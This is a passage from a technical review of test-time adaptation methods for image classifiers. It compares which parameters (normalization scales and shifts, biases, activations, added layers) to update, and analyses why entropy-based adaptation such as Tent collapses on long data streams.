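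| Confident pseudo-labels over the head | 73.3% | 84.7% | 66.4% | 47.0% | 67.9% |
| SHOT | 61.6% | 84.8% | 68.0% | 34.6% | 62.3% |
| T3A | 76.0% | 85.1% | 68.2% | 44.6% | 68.5% |

Entropy minimization over the head lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points. Tent gained only 0.2 points over the unadapted model because the new normalization statistics lowered accuracy before the learned scales and shifts (γ and β) raised it by 1.5 points. On a ResNet-18, updating the head lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, while learning γ and β raised it by 1.1.

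The added normalization layer in the table sits directly before the head. Adapting its statistics, scales and shifts gave lower average accuracy than adapting the head itself, and much lower accuracy on VLCS. The new statistics may have caused much of that drop in accuracy, but the result suggests that Tent's advantage comes from adapting layers throughout the network, not simply from using γ and β.

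T3A's lead over Tent is only half a point, and Tent did better on PACS. Iwasawa and Matsuo chose all settings using the training domains. When they used labelled data from the test domain instead, Tent performed about as well as T3A. T3A is easier to use in practice because it has only one setting to choose and no learning rate. SHOT was designed for repeated passes over the data but had to adapt online here, which may help explain its low average.

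*Test-Time Adaptation via Self-Training with Nearest Neighbor Information* (2022) extends the idea by adding small trainable modules on top of a frozen feature extractor. It reports better results than Tent and T3A on domain generalization and image corruptions, so adaptation can improve results on corrupted images without changing the features.

Some baselines labeled "Tent" in results tables update parameters outside the normalization layers. *Test-time Ego-Exo-centric Adaptation for Action Anticipation* (2026) uses a video model without batch normalization, so its Tent baseline updates bias parameters in the prediction head. A poor result for such a baseline provides little evidence about how well updating γ and β works.

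### Sending true labels to the head

*WISE-ATTA*, from September 2026, updates the normalization parameters by minimizing entropy, and also updates the head with a cross-entropy loss whenever it receives a true label, which happens for at most one image per batch. The stated reason is that a true label gives reliable information about the boundary between classes, which updating only the normalization parameters might not fully use.

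Cross-entropy with labels also penalizes the scaling shortcut when the top prediction is wrong. In the example with logits 2, 1 and 0, doubling the head lowers the entropy whichever class is correct, but it raises the cross-entropy if the correct class is not the one with logit 2.

To decide which component the label should update, the paper first adapts the normalization parameters and then applies the supervised step to different components. Updating only the head was the most stable choice across models and datasets. In ViT-B/16, updating intermediate transformer blocks gave highly variable and often worse results. In ResNet-50, using the label to update the later stages sharply increased error. A single labelled image seems to be too little data for changing so many weights. These results are stronger evidence against updating whole blocks than against using the label to update γ and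 β.

With one label per batch of 64, *WISE-ATTA* had an error of 51.6% on ImageNet-C at the highest severity when the model was reset for each corruption. ETA, a version of EATA that uses no labels, was close at 52.0%, while Tent had 56.9%. The labels mattered more when the model went through all the corruptions without a reset. *WISE-ATTA* then had an error of 53.3%, compared with 56.9% for ETA and 70.9% for Tent.

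These results are for labels that arrive immediately. On a set of sketches, with labels for half the batches, delaying the labels by 200 batches raised the error of ViT-B/16 from 58.0% to 93.0%, but that of ResNet-50 only from 64.6% to 66.2%.

### Using the frozen head as a map

*The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) introduced OriTTA in October. OriTTA develops SHOT's idea of fixed targets but updates only γ and β. It freezes the head and, in ViT-B/16, also the final normalization layer.

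Before adaptation, OriTTA uses the source model to generate one artificial image per class that the model confidently assigns to that class. From these images and the head's weights, it computes a reference point ω where the class scores are close together. The target for class c is

μ_c = ω + s · (w_c − w̄)/‖w_c − w̄‖

where w_c is the head's vector for the class, w̄ is the average of all these vectors, and s is the typical distance of the artificial images from ω. Subtracting w̄ removes a component that adds the same amount to every logit and so cannot affect the prediction.

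During adaptation, OriTTA selects images whose features already lie near the target of their predicted class and turns these features towards the class's direction. A second loss pulls features inward if they are too far from ω. Because the logits are nearly equal at ω, doubling a feature's distance from it roughly doubles the differences between them, so this loss directly limits the scaling shortcut. OriTTA also stores one image per class, regularly pulls the stored images' features back towards their targets, and resets the model if it assigns more than a quarter of these images to a single class.

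Hwang and colleagues tested OriTTA on one image at a time. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, resetting the model for each corruption, OriTTA reached 49.6% accuracy with a group-normalized ResNet-50, compared with 46.9% for ReCAP, the best alternative, and 24.1% for Tent. On ViT-B/16, OriTTA reached 65.6%, ReCAP 65.0% and Tent 51.0%. In 100 runs on fog with the ResNet-50, Tent's accuracy fell below 5% every time, while OriTTA's never did. Both OriTTA and Tent update scales and shifts, so the choice of parameters cannot explain the difference.

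A 1,000-class head uses at most 999 directions of ResNet-50's 2,048-dimensional feature space to compare classes. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, OriTTA's accuracy fell by 2.6 points when it computed its losses in the full space, including directions that cannot affect the prediction. However, they start from a frozen head, so their results do not show whether a head that also adapted would do worse.

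## Updating biases, activation parameters or chosen layers instead

Several alternatives to Tent update only biases, activation functions, small added modules or a few chosen layers. Some have lower error than Tent in published comparisons, but many of those comparisons also change the learning rate or which layers are updated. The depth of the updated layers may matter more than the type of parameter. On corrupted images, updating early layers usually helps most, and updating the last layers often increases error.

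### What a bias-only update changes

The convolutions in a ResNet have no biases, because batch normalization would subtract any constant they added. A bias-only update therefore changes the shifts β and the bias of the classifier head. In ResNet-50, these are 26,560 + 1,000 = 27,560 parameters, about half as many as Tent updates.

A transformer has biases in its linear layers too. ViT-B/16 has the following:

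| Biases in ViT-B/16 | Number |
|---|---|
| Layer-normalization shifts β | 19,200 |
| Queries, keys and values in attention | 27,648 |
| Attention output | 9,216 |
| First linear layer after attention | 36,864 |
| Second linear layer after attention | 9,216 |
| Patch embedding and classifier head | 1,768 |
| All | 103,912 |

Here a bias-only update changes 2.7 times as many parameters as Tent does, but many of them are redundant. Each β feeds a linear layer whose own bias could produce the same effect. The 9,216 key biases have no effect. Adding a bias b to every key k changes a query q's attention score from q·k to q·k + q·b, and the softmax cancels q·b because it is the same for every key.

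Biases can change how easily a channel activates, but only a scale can amplify or weaken it. In *Ramen*'s one-step analysis, nearly all the correction came from the scales. That analysis covers only a normalization layer directly before the class scores, so shifts in earlier layers could still matter.

Published tests comparing updates to γ alone, β alone and both under the entropy loss are hard to find. Wang and colleagues update both in every layer, as do most later methods. BitFit (2021) trains only the biases of a language model and can come close to training all its weights, but it learns from labels. *GS-Bias* (2025) learns biases at test time, but it adds them to a vision-language model as new parameters. Bias-only updates save little memory when normalization uses the current data, so there has been little practical reason to test them.

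### Learnable activation functions

The closest thing to a shift-only test is an ablation in *AcTTA*, from March 2026. This method makes the activation functions adjustable and trains them with the same losses as existing methods, including Tent's entropy loss. It replaces an activation function φ, such as ReLU or GELU, with

g(x) = φ(u) + [λ₋ + (λ₊ − λ₋) · sigmoid(κu)] · u, where u = x − c

Each channel has three learnable numbers. The centre c moves the point around which the function bends, λ₊ changes the slope for large positive inputs, and λ₋ changes it for large negative ones. The constant κ sets how sharply the function changes from one slope to the other. All three learnable numbers start at zero, so the model is unchanged before the first update.

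ReLU outputs zero for every negative input and blocks the gradient there. If a corruption pushes useful features below zero, the network loses both the features and their gradients. A nonzero slope λ₋ for negative inputs lets both through.

The ablation compares combinations of these parameters with γ and β. WRN-28 is a wide ResNet with 28 layers and batch normalization. The figures are error rates at the highest severity, with 128 images per batch:

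| Updated parameters | Learning rate | WRN-28, CIFAR-10-C | ViT-B/16, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.52% | 62.10% |
| γ, β (Tent) | standard | 18.51% | 53.85% |
| γ, β, c | standard | 18.21% | 53.89% |
| γ, β, λ₊ | standard | 18.39% | 53.85% |
| γ, β, λ₋ | standard | 18.40% | 52.40% |
| γ, β, λ₊, λ₋, c | standard | 18.06% | 52.37% |
| c | 10 times higher | 17.50% | 61.56% |
| λ₊, c | 10 times higher | 17.15% | 60.88% |
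| λ₋, c | 10 times higher | 17.21% | 55.58% |
| λ₊, λ₋, c | 10 times higher | 17.03% | 55.30% |

Updating only the activation parameters worked better than Tent on the convolutional network but worse on the transformer, where updating them together with γ and β worked best. *AcTTA* therefore recommends freezing γ and β in networks with batch normalization, arguing that changing them can amplify noise from the batch statistics.

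The results for WRN-28 allow a simpler explanation. Every ReLU in this network directly follows a batch-normalization layer. If the transition between the slopes is sharp and λ₋ is zero, the adjusted activation is

(1 + λ₊) · ReLU(γx̂ + β − c) = ReLU((1 + λ₊)γx̂ + (1 + λ₊)(β − c))

as long as 1 + λ₊ is positive. Changing c is then the same as changing the shift, and changing λ₊ rescales γ and β together. Only λ₋ gives the network something new, yet it lowered the error by just 0.12 points, from 17.15% to 17.03%. Updating c and λ₊ had already produced 1.36 points of the 1.48-point gain over Tent.

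Updating c alone is therefore effectively a β-only update, and its error is a point lower than Tent's. But it also differs from Tent in its learning rate, which is ten times as large, and in the depth of the layers it updates. The full set of activation parameters has 3,408 numbers, or three for each of 1,136 channels, and the first of the network's three stages has exactly 1,136 normalized channels. The run with c alone therefore trained the equivalent of 1,136 shifts in the first stage, while Tent updated all 17,952 of the network's scales and shifts.

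On CIFAR-100-C with WRN-40, a related network, raising the learning rate for all of Tent's parameters from 0.001 to 0.01 increased its error from 35.25% to 51.57%. The same change reduced the activation method's error from 37.61% to 34.56%. With the better rate for each, the activation method's error is only 0.7 points lower than Tent's, and at 0.001 Tent's is more than two points lower. The comparison does not include Tent with only the first-stage γ and β updated at the higher rate.

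One of the joint runs also suggests that larger early steps are responsible. Updating c along with γ and β does not let WRN-28 compute anything new, but it lowered the error from 18.51% to 18.21%. The gradients of β and c are equal and opposite, so Adam moves them by the same amount in opposite directions, and the effective shift β − c in the first stage changes twice as fast.

In ViT-B/16, a linear layer precedes each GELU, so changing c is the same as changing that layer's bias. Updating only c reduced the error by about half a point. Nearly all the benefit of the activation parameters came from λ₋, whose effect neither γ nor β can reproduce. The result is only weak evidence against bias-only updates in transformers, because the test left out most of the biases. It also used gradient descent with momentum, whose steps shrink with the gradient, whereas the CIFAR runs used Adam. Finally,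 it had only 5,000 images per corruption, enough for 40 updates, which favours parameters that adapt quickly.

Very few parameters can be enough. When all the channels in a layer shared three parameters, WRN-28 had only 24 trainable parameters, and its error was 18.78%, compared with 18.51% for Tent and 20.61% for new statistics alone. Giving every pixel its own parameters raised the parameter count to 3.5 million and the error to 58.80%.

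The benefit also depends on which method supplies the loss. On ImageNet-C, adjustable activations reduced Tent's error on ResNet-50 from 66.50% to 64.95%. But with DeYO on ViT-B/16, they raised the error from 47.73% to 49.64%. They also increased peak memory use by 56% and running time by 46% compared with Tent in the WRN-28 test.

### Buffer layers

Kim, Han and Hwang (2025), in *Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation*, leave all the original weights unchanged, including γ and β, and train small added modules instead. A Buffer layer applies a 1×1 and a 3×3 convolution to a layer's output a and adds the result to that output:

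a_new = a + α · [conv₁(a) + conv₃(a)]

where α is a learned number that sets the strength of the correction. The convolutions start with random weights and need no training on source data, unlike the networks that EcoTTA adds. The batch-normalization layers still use statistics from the test batch.

A Buffer layer has many more parameters than Tent updates in a normalization layer of the same width. If both convolutions keep the number of channels, a Buffer layer for 160 channels, the width of WRN-28's first stage, has 10 × 160² = 256,000 convolution weights, while a normalization layer has 320 scales and shifts. A Buffer layer can also mix channels, which γ and β cannot do. *MixTTA* adds this ability inside the normalization layer with far fewer parameters than a Buffer layer.

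The main comparison keeps each adaptation method's loss and changes only what it updates. With Tent's loss, the error rates were:

| Test | Batch size | Unadapted | New statistics alone | γ and β | Buffer layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, WRN-28 | 2 | 43.52% | 32.91% | 82.56% | 37.05% |
| CIFAR-10-C, WRN-28 | 4 | 43.52% | 31.89% | 51.36% | 29.11% |
| CIFAR-10-C, WRN-28 | 16 | 43.52% | 30.90% | 23.12% | 20.32% |
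| CIFAR-100-C, WRN-40 | 2 | 46.75% | 42.54% | 98.11% | 89.90% |
| CIFAR-100-C, WRN-40 | 4 | 46.75% | 41.79% | 87.70% | 55.72% |
| CIFAR-100-C, WRN-40 | 16 | 46.75% | 40.39% | 40.47% | 39.30% |

Updating buffer layers worked better than updating γ and β in every row, by up to 45 points. But with two images per batch, it did worse than only recomputing the normalization statistics. On CIFAR-100-C with batches of two or four, it did worse than no adaptation.

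The learning rate, which was 0.001 at every batch size, probably explains most of the large gaps. Smaller batches mean more steps and noisier gradients, so they usually need a lower rate. In their later work, *AcTTA*, Kim, Han and Hwang used a rate ten times lower for batches of four, and Tent's error with the same networks was 30.36% on CIFAR-10-C and 57.35% on CIFAR-100-C. This shrinks the Buffer layers' advantage at this batch size from 22 points to about one on CIFAR-10-C, and from 32 points to less than two on CIFAR-100-C. A lower rate might have helped the Buffer layers too.

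On ImageNet-C, updating γ and β worked better than updating Buffer layers. With a batch-normalized ResNet-50 and 16 images per batch, Tent's error was 63.61%, compared with 71.04% for Buffer layers and 63.48% for updating both. Kim and colleagues suggest updating both when batches are large enough for reliable statistics.

Freezing the original weights does not always prevent collapse either. Kim and colleagues also ran the model through all the corruptions in sequence, in batches of 16, without a reset. On CIFAR-10-C, Buffer layers kept the average error at 29.17%, while updating γ and β raised it to 86.90%. On CIFAR-100-C, both versions collapsed, with errors of 97.66% and 98.35%. Removing the Buffer layers restores the source model, but restoring a saved copy of γ and β does the same for Tent.

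### Early layers for corruptions, late layers for new labels

The position of the Buffer layers greatly affected the error. With batches of four on CIFAR-10-C, the error was 29.35% when they were in the early part of the network, 33.86% in the middle and 64.64% near the end. With batches of 128, placing them in both the early and middle parts gave the lowest error, 18.33%.

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, offer an explanation for this pattern. They fine-tuned one block of a network at a time on a small labelled set from the new distribution and found that the best block depended on the type of shift. One example of each type shows the pattern:

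| What changes | Example | Best block | Accuracy, best block | Accuracy, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The input | Corrupted images (CIFAR-10-C) | First | 82.8% | 79.9% |
| The features | New kinds of object within each class (Entity-30) | Middle | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| The output | Class numbers in reverse order (CIFAR-Flip) | Last | 93.8% | 85.9% |

Corruption changes an image's local details but not the relation between shapes and classes, so the later layers may already be right. Fine-tuning them on a small sample can then only make them overfit. The advantage of tuning only the first block shrank as the amount of labelled data grew.

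In a two-layer network, f(x) = vᵀ · ReLU(Bx), the right layer to update depends on how the data has changed. If the corruption multiplies every input by an invertible matrix A, replacing B with BA⁻¹ restores every output. Changing only v may not be enough, because the ReLU may already have discarded information needed to restore the outputs. If instead the inputs stay the same and every label changes sign, replacing v with −v solves the problem, but changing only B may not. For example, if all the entries of v are positive, no choice of B can produce a negative output.

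Lee and colleagues also added noise to the weights of one block of a network. When they added it to the first block, tuning that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for tuning all the weights and 33.7% for tuning only the last layer.

These experiments used labels, but the result for corruptions also holds without them. Lee and colleagues applied MEMO to different parts of the network. When updates accumulated over ImageNet-C, updating the first block gave 49.0% accuracy, the last layer 46.5% and all the weights 1.8%, compared with 46.5% for the unadapted model. When the model was reset after every image, updating all the weights did best, at 47.8%, and the first block reached only 46.7%. Restricting the update to early layers therefore helped only when errors could build up.

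These runs updated every weight in the chosen layers, not just γ and β. In methods that update only normalization parameters, updating the top layers also seems to add little. SAR and DeYO keep the normalization parameters in those layers fixed, and *POEM* (2025) reports that updating only the shallow layers' normalization parameters works about as well as updating all of them.

Freezing the top layers saves little GPU time, as *POEM* also notes, since the gradient must still pass through them. Freezing the early layers would save more, but those are the layers most worth updating when the inputs are corrupted.

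How far into the network the update should reach depends on the architecture. *AcTTA* reports the error when different fractions of the activation functions are adjustable:

| Network and test | About 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-40, CIFAR-100-C | 36.17% | 35.14% | 34.05% | 35.13% | 44.97% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | 67.67% | 67.02% | 65.89% | 63.45% | 63.47% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-C | 56.29% | 51.40% | 52.47% | 57.81% | 65.84% |

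For ViT-B/16, the choice of depth changed the error by 14 points. Making every activation adjustable was worse than not adapting for ViT-B/16, but nearly the best choice for ResNet-50. A user without labels can't run this comparison, so the paper uses half the network as a compromise.

### Choosing layers during adaptation

If the best layer depends on the shift, a method could try to find it from the unlabelled data. GALA, by Sahoo, ElAraby and colleagues (2024), in *A Layer Selection Approach to Test Time Adaptation*, looks for layers whose updates keep pointing in the same direction. For each layer, it compares the proposed update u with D, the total change to that layer since a recent reference point:

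cos α = u · (u + D) / (‖u‖ ‖u + D‖)

GALA updates only the layer with the highest score, and skips the sample if no layer exceeds a threshold, normally 0.75. If a layer has moved by D = (1, 0), an update of (0.1, 0) scores 1 and passes, while an update of (0, 0.1), at a right angle to D, scores about 0.1 and fails. An update of (0, 2) has the same direction as (0, 0.1), but it scores 0.89 and passes because it is large compared with D. Sahoo and colleagues recognize this effect and consider it useful early on, when a layer has moved too little to have a reliable direction. GALA also moves the reference point every 20 samples so that a layer can change direction.

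On the four image benchmarks that Iwasawa and Matsuo used to test T3A, GALA with a pseudo-label loss raised the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 67.9% to 69.8%. Updating all layers with the same loss lowered it to 63.9%. With the SHOT loss, accuracy was 69.2% with GALA and 63.0% when all layers were updated.

Sahoo and colleagues adapted one of the four blocks of a ResNet-18 at a time to see how much the choice matters. The best block varied with the distribution shift, and sometimes with the loss under the same distribution shift. On selected cases where the choice mattered a lot, accuracy averaged 64.1% with the best block, 43.5% with the worst and 53.6% when all four were adapted. GALA reached 59.4% without the labels needed to find the best block.

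On CIFAR-10-C, GALA at best did about as well as new normalization statistics alone, which require no choice of layer. Across the whole sequence of corruptions without a reset, GALA reduced the error of WRN-28 from 43.5% to 28.7% with pseudo-labels and to 20.5% with the SHOT loss, while updating all the layers raised it to almost 90%. In *AcTTA*, new statistics alone gave 20.6% on the same network and corruptions. Sahoo and colleagues compare GALA with updates to all layers and with other selection rules, but not with updating only γ and β.

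Later methods use other signals, some of which seem to conflict. According to Maharana and colleagues, LAW gives larger steps to layers with large squared gradients, while PALM, from 2025, selects layers with small gradients. PALM's gradients come from the divergence between a softened prediction p and the uniform distribution u over K classes. This divergence is just the entropy with its sign reversed, plus a constant:

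KL(p ‖ u) = log K − H(p)

PALM thus updates the layers that least affect the entropy of the softened prediction. LAW computes its gradients from a different loss, so its rule is not the exact opposite of PALM's, but the two rules show that there is little agreement on what makes a layer worth adapting.

Maharana and colleagues also report that about 63% of the parameters PALM selects are the γ and β of batch-normalization layers. This figure may count arrays of parameters instead of individual numbers. If it does, PALM selects γ and β about as often as a random choice would, because 50 of the 80 arrays in WRN-28, or 62.5%, hold the scales or shifts of a normalization layer. If the figure counts individual numbers, it would seem to support Tent's choice independently, since γ and β make up less than 1% of a network's weights.

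## Whether the restriction prevents drift

Updating only the scales and shifts, γ and β, does not by itself prevent drift, the gradual loss of what the source model had learned as unsupervised updates accumulate. Wang and colleagues chose these parameters partly because changing all the weights could make the model diverge from its training. The restriction leaves the other weights unchanged, but a few scales and shifts can still change every prediction. Their method, Tent, has ended up less accurate than the unadapted model on several test sets and on most of the long streams in published experiments.

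### What freezing the weights guarantees

Tent never changes the frozen weights, so recovering the source model requires restoring only γ and β and, with batch normalization, the source means and variances. For ResNet-50, these are 106,240 numbers, or about 0.4 MB. Someone who updates all the weights can recover the source model just as completely, but needs a saved copy of the whole network.

Freezing the other weights does not guarantee useful predictions. If all 768 scale parameters γ in the last normalization layer of ViT-B/16 fall to zero, the logits W(γx̂ + β) + b become Wβ + b for every image, and the model collapses completely, always predicting the same class.

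In *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, which introduced EATA, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) measured how much source knowledge a model loses during adaptation. They ran Tent on a ResNet-50 through the ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity, without resetting the model, and tested it on clean images after each corruption. After the first three corruptions, accuracy on both clean and corrupted images fell rapidly towards 0%. The model could also adapt to the clean images during these tests, so outdated normalization statistics do not explain the loss. Tent had not changed the convolutions or the head, but the network could no longer classify the kind of image it was trained on.

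### How a few parameters can move a model far

Small changes in many layers can add up. Suppose an update changes the output of each normalization layer by 1%, and each later layer multiplies any change in its input by a factor k. After L layers, the total change is at most

0.01 · (1 + k + k² + … + k^(L−1))

For the 25 normalization layers of ViT-B/16, this limit is 9% if k is 0.9, 25% if k is 1 and 98% if k is 1.1. Random changes would partly cancel and stay well below the limit, but Tent's changes are not random because they all follow the gradient to lower the same entropy. Later normalization layers remove some effects, such as a common rescaling of the channels, but not changes in the channels' relative strength.

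Even two scales can be enough for collapse. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, trained a small model to separate two clouds of points. It consists of a batch-normalization layer with two channels and a linear classifier, and during adaptation only the two scales change. A simplified version shows what can go wrong. Let s be +1 or −1 depending on the class, and let n be noise with a variance of 25. After standardization, the channels contain (s + n)/5.1 and (s − n)/5.1. If the classifier adds them, its logit is

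z = [(γ₁ + γ₂)s + (γ₁ − γ₂)n] / 5.1

With both scales at 1, the noise cancels and every prediction is correct, but the logits are small and the average entropy is 0.67. With scales of 2 and 0, the noise makes the logits larger, which lowers the average entropy to 0.46. The second setting is therefore better under the entropy objective, but accuracy falls to 58% because the sign of the logit now depends mostly on the noise.

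In the experiment by Press and colleagues, the corruption also rotated the data slightly, which let the gradient move towards the noise. When the noise had a variance of 4 in its main direction, accuracy rose and stayed high. With a variance of 25, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed as the scales passed the best setting and kept moving, so a short test would have shown only the improvement.

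The restriction also doesn't limit how far each parameter moves. That depends on the learning rate and the number of updates. *AcTTA* reports Tent's error on CIFAR-100-C for a range of settings, with γ and β as the only parameters updated by gradient in a WRN-40:

| Learning rate | 4 images per batch | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 57.37% | 41.54% | 38.93% | 38.61% |
| 0.001 | 87.80% | 40.10% | 35.62% | 35.25% |
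| 0.005 | 97.61% | 81.49% | 43.47% | 38.46% |
| 0.01 | 98.51% | 94.41% | 73.28% | 51.57% |

The lowest error (35.25%) and the highest (98.51%) come from the same network and the same set of parameters. Random guessing among 100 classes would give an error of 99%.

Adam, the optimizer in these runs, moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate in each step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 images, the 10,000 images of one corruption take 79 steps, so a parameter can move by only about 0.08. Batches of four take 2,500 steps, which raises the limit to about 2.5, or to 25 if the learning rate is 0.01. A scale that starts near 1 can then reach zero, change sign or grow many times larger.

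Distance is only part of the explanation. With batches of four and a learning rate of 0.0001, the limit on distance is 0.25, but the error was 57.37%. In the Buffer-layer experiments of Kim, Han and Hwang, the same kind of network had a lower error both without adaptation and with new statistics alone. No learning rate in the table would therefore have made Tent worth using at that batch size, and a user without labels could not have known this from the falling entropy.

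### Failures on a single test set

Tent can lower accuracy well before a stream becomes long. *MixTTA* (2026) reports baselines for a vision transformer on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of about 50,000 drawings of the ImageNet classes. The model classified 18.2% of the drawings correctly without adaptation, 8.8% with Tent when the drawings were shuffled and came in ordinary batches, and 5.3% with Tent when they were sorted by class. On a mixture of all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity, Tent reduced accuracy from 31.6% to 16.2%.

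Methods that update the same kind of parameters but select or weight the images did far better in these tests. EATA reached 36.9% on the drawings and 56.3% on the mixed corruptions, and ReCAP reached 42.1% and 60.1%. Methods that updated only scales and shifts thus produced both large gains and large losses.

In the original Tent paper, Wang and colleagues had already reported a case where the method failed. When they adapted a model trained on MNIST digits to SVHN house numbers, the error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%, while a method that trained on both datasets together reached 38.7%. Tent had worked well in the opposite direction, from SVHN to MNIST. The MNIST model was wrong on about seven in ten SVHN images before adaptation, so most of the predictions that Tent reinforced were wrong.

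Low initial accuracy does not always lead to failure. On ImageNet-C images with severe Gaussian noise, a ResNet-50 classified 2.2% correctly before adaptation and 28.4% with Tent. Part of that gain came from new normalization statistics, before γ and β had changed, and this may have given the entropy updates a better starting point.

### Failures with and without batch statistics

Batch normalization adds a second source of instability, the statistics of each batch. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, which introduced SAR, compared Tent on networks with different normalization layers. The table shows accuracy on a mixed stream of 750,000 images with all 15 corruptions:

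| Network | Unadapted, severity 5 | Tent, severity 5 | Unadapted, severity 3 | Tent, severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalization | 18.0% | 2.3% | 39.7% | 41.1% |
| ResNet-50, group normalization | 30.6% | 13.4% | 54.0% | 33.1% |
| ViT-B/16, layer normalization | 29.9% | 16.5% | 53.8% | 70.2% |

With batch normalization, part of the damage may come from standardizing different corruptions with the same mean and variance. Raising the batch size from 64 to 1,024 improved accuracy at severity 5 from 2.3% to 16.4%, but it also cut the number of updates by a factor of 16, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. Group and layer normalization use no batch statistics. Tent changed only γ and β in those networks, so the whole loss of accuracy must come from the changes to these parameters.

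The transformer's results also depended heavily on the data. The same update gained 16 points at moderate severity and lost 13 at the highest.

Niu and colleagues then tracked a single collapse in the group-normalized ResNet-50, on images with Gaussian noise. At severity 5, the predictions narrowed until the model assigned nearly all the images to the same class. The gradient norm jumped as the collapse began and then fell almost to zero. At severity 3, the norm stayed in a stable range and the model worked well. A collapse is hard to reverse because, once the gradient is near zero, further updates barely change the model.

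SAR also updates only the normalization parameters, but it ignores images whose predictions have high entropy and favours parameter settings where small changes barely affect the entropy. On the transformer, with images sorted by class, these two measures raised average accuracy from 47.6% with plain entropy minimization to 54.5%, but accuracy was still only 19.7% on snow and 22.1% on frost. Adding an automatic reset of γ and β raised accuracy to 49.1% on snow, 48.3% on frost and 58.2% on average.

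Limiting the size of each update directly worked less well. On shot noise, clipping the gradient norm at 0.1 kept the transformer stable but barely improved on no adaptation, and the transformer still collapsed with a limit of 1.0.

### Accuracy on long streams

To test adaptation over longer periods, Press and colleagues built Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), a benchmark with 7.5 million images per run, ten times the length of the usual sequence of ImageNet-C corruptions. Each image has two corruptions, and one gradually fades while the other grows. They chose severities that keep the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 roughly constant, so a steady decline in an adapted model comes from its updates, not from harder images.

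The table gives average accuracy for a ResNet-50 with 64 images per batch. ETA is EATA without its penalty on changes to γ and β, and RDumb is ETA with a reset every 1,000 steps.

| Method | What it updates by gradient | ImageNet-C in sequence | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New statistics | nothing | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
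| Tent | γ and β | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA | γ and β | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | γ and β, with a penalty | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | γ and β, with resets | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |
| CoTTA | all weights | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |

Tent was less accurate than the unadapted model on all four streams. Updating only the normalization statistics avoided this because they come from the current batch and carry no errors forward. Short tests can be misleading, as ETA was second only to RDumb on the usual sequence but had an accuracy of 1.1% on the medium CCC stream.

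ETA, EATA and RDumb select images the same way and update the same parameters. On the medium stream, their accuracies ranged from 1.1% to 38.9%, depending on whether anything kept γ and β near their source values. This is strong evidence that the choice of parameters did not provide the stability.

EATA's penalty is

R = λ Σᵢ ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

where the sum runs over the scales and shifts, θᵢ⁰ is a parameter's source value and λ sets the overall strength. The importance ωᵢ is the average squared gradient of the source model's loss with its own predictions as labels. Niu and colleagues (2022) computed it from 2,000 clean images, while Press and colleagues used the first 2,000 images of the stream. A parameter with a large ωᵢ can therefore move less than one that hardly affects the predictions.

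The penalty did not protect a vision transformer on long streams. On the usual ImageNet-C sequence, EATA raised its accuracy from 40.1% to 44.4%, but on the medium CCC stream EATA reached only 38.5%, below the unadapted model's 42.0%. On the hard stream, EATA reached 8.6% and the unadapted model 22.0%. Doubling λ from 2,000 to 4,000 further reduced EATA's accuracy on the medium stream, to 16.5%. One possible reason is that the updates overshoot the source values. A plain gradient step on the penalty with learning rate η multiplies a parameter's distance from its source value by 1 − 2ηλωᵢ, so the distance grows if ηλωᵢ exceeds 1.

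Press and colleagues ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C for 100 million images without a collapse, and they conclude that the dataset is too easy a test of long-term stability. In the Buffer-layer experiments, however, Tent collapsed on a single pass through the same corruptions, perhaps because the batches were small and the learning rate was too high for them.

### Restricted and full updates on the same stream

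A direct test of the drift argument would compare restricted and unrestricted updates on the same long sequence of images, with the same loss and a separately tuned learning rate for each. Published tests of this kind are hard to find.

CoTTA, which originally updates all the weights, is the nearest substitute in the table. It was more accurate than Tent on all four streams, and more accurate than ETA on the medium and hard CCC streams. CoTTA also uses a teacher and random resets, so the comparison shows only that such safeguards can matter more than the number of updated parameters. Even with these safeguards, CoTTA was less accurate than the unadapted model on all three CCC streams.

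Kojima, Matsuo and Iwasawa held the loss and learning rate constant in their transformer experiments, but they tested only one corruption at a time. On the seven corruptions where the full update did harm, updating only γ and β kept the average error about 20 points lower, so the restriction reduced the damage over tens of thousands of images. Tent's results on CCC suggest that the restriction delays collapse more than it prevents it.

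### What to monitor without labels

Predicted-class counts are the most direct warning sign, because a collapsing model predicts fewer and fewer classes. They can be summarized as the effective number of classes in use, exp(H(p̄)), where p̄ is the average prediction over the last few thousand images and H(p̄) is its entropy. This value is 1,000 when predictions are spread evenly over 1,000 classes, but only 2.8 when one class receives 90% and the other 999 share the rest equally.

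A low value can also be correct if most of the images show one class. Running the source model on a sample of the same images helps distinguish the two cases, and it needs only a second copy of γ, β and any source statistics. If the source model's predictions stay varied while the adapted model's narrow to a few classes, drift is the more likely explanation. The source model may be inaccurate on these images, but it can serve as a reference because it does not drift.

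The distance of γ and β from their source values is easy to compute but less reliable as a warning. When Press and colleagues ran ETA on the medium CCC stream without resets, the parameters grew in every layer, but the growth became visible only after accuracy had collapsed. A small distance therefore does not show that the model is safe, though a large one is a reason to check it. Weighting each parameter's change by its importance, as EATA does, would make the measure more informative, because equal changes in two scales can have very different effects.

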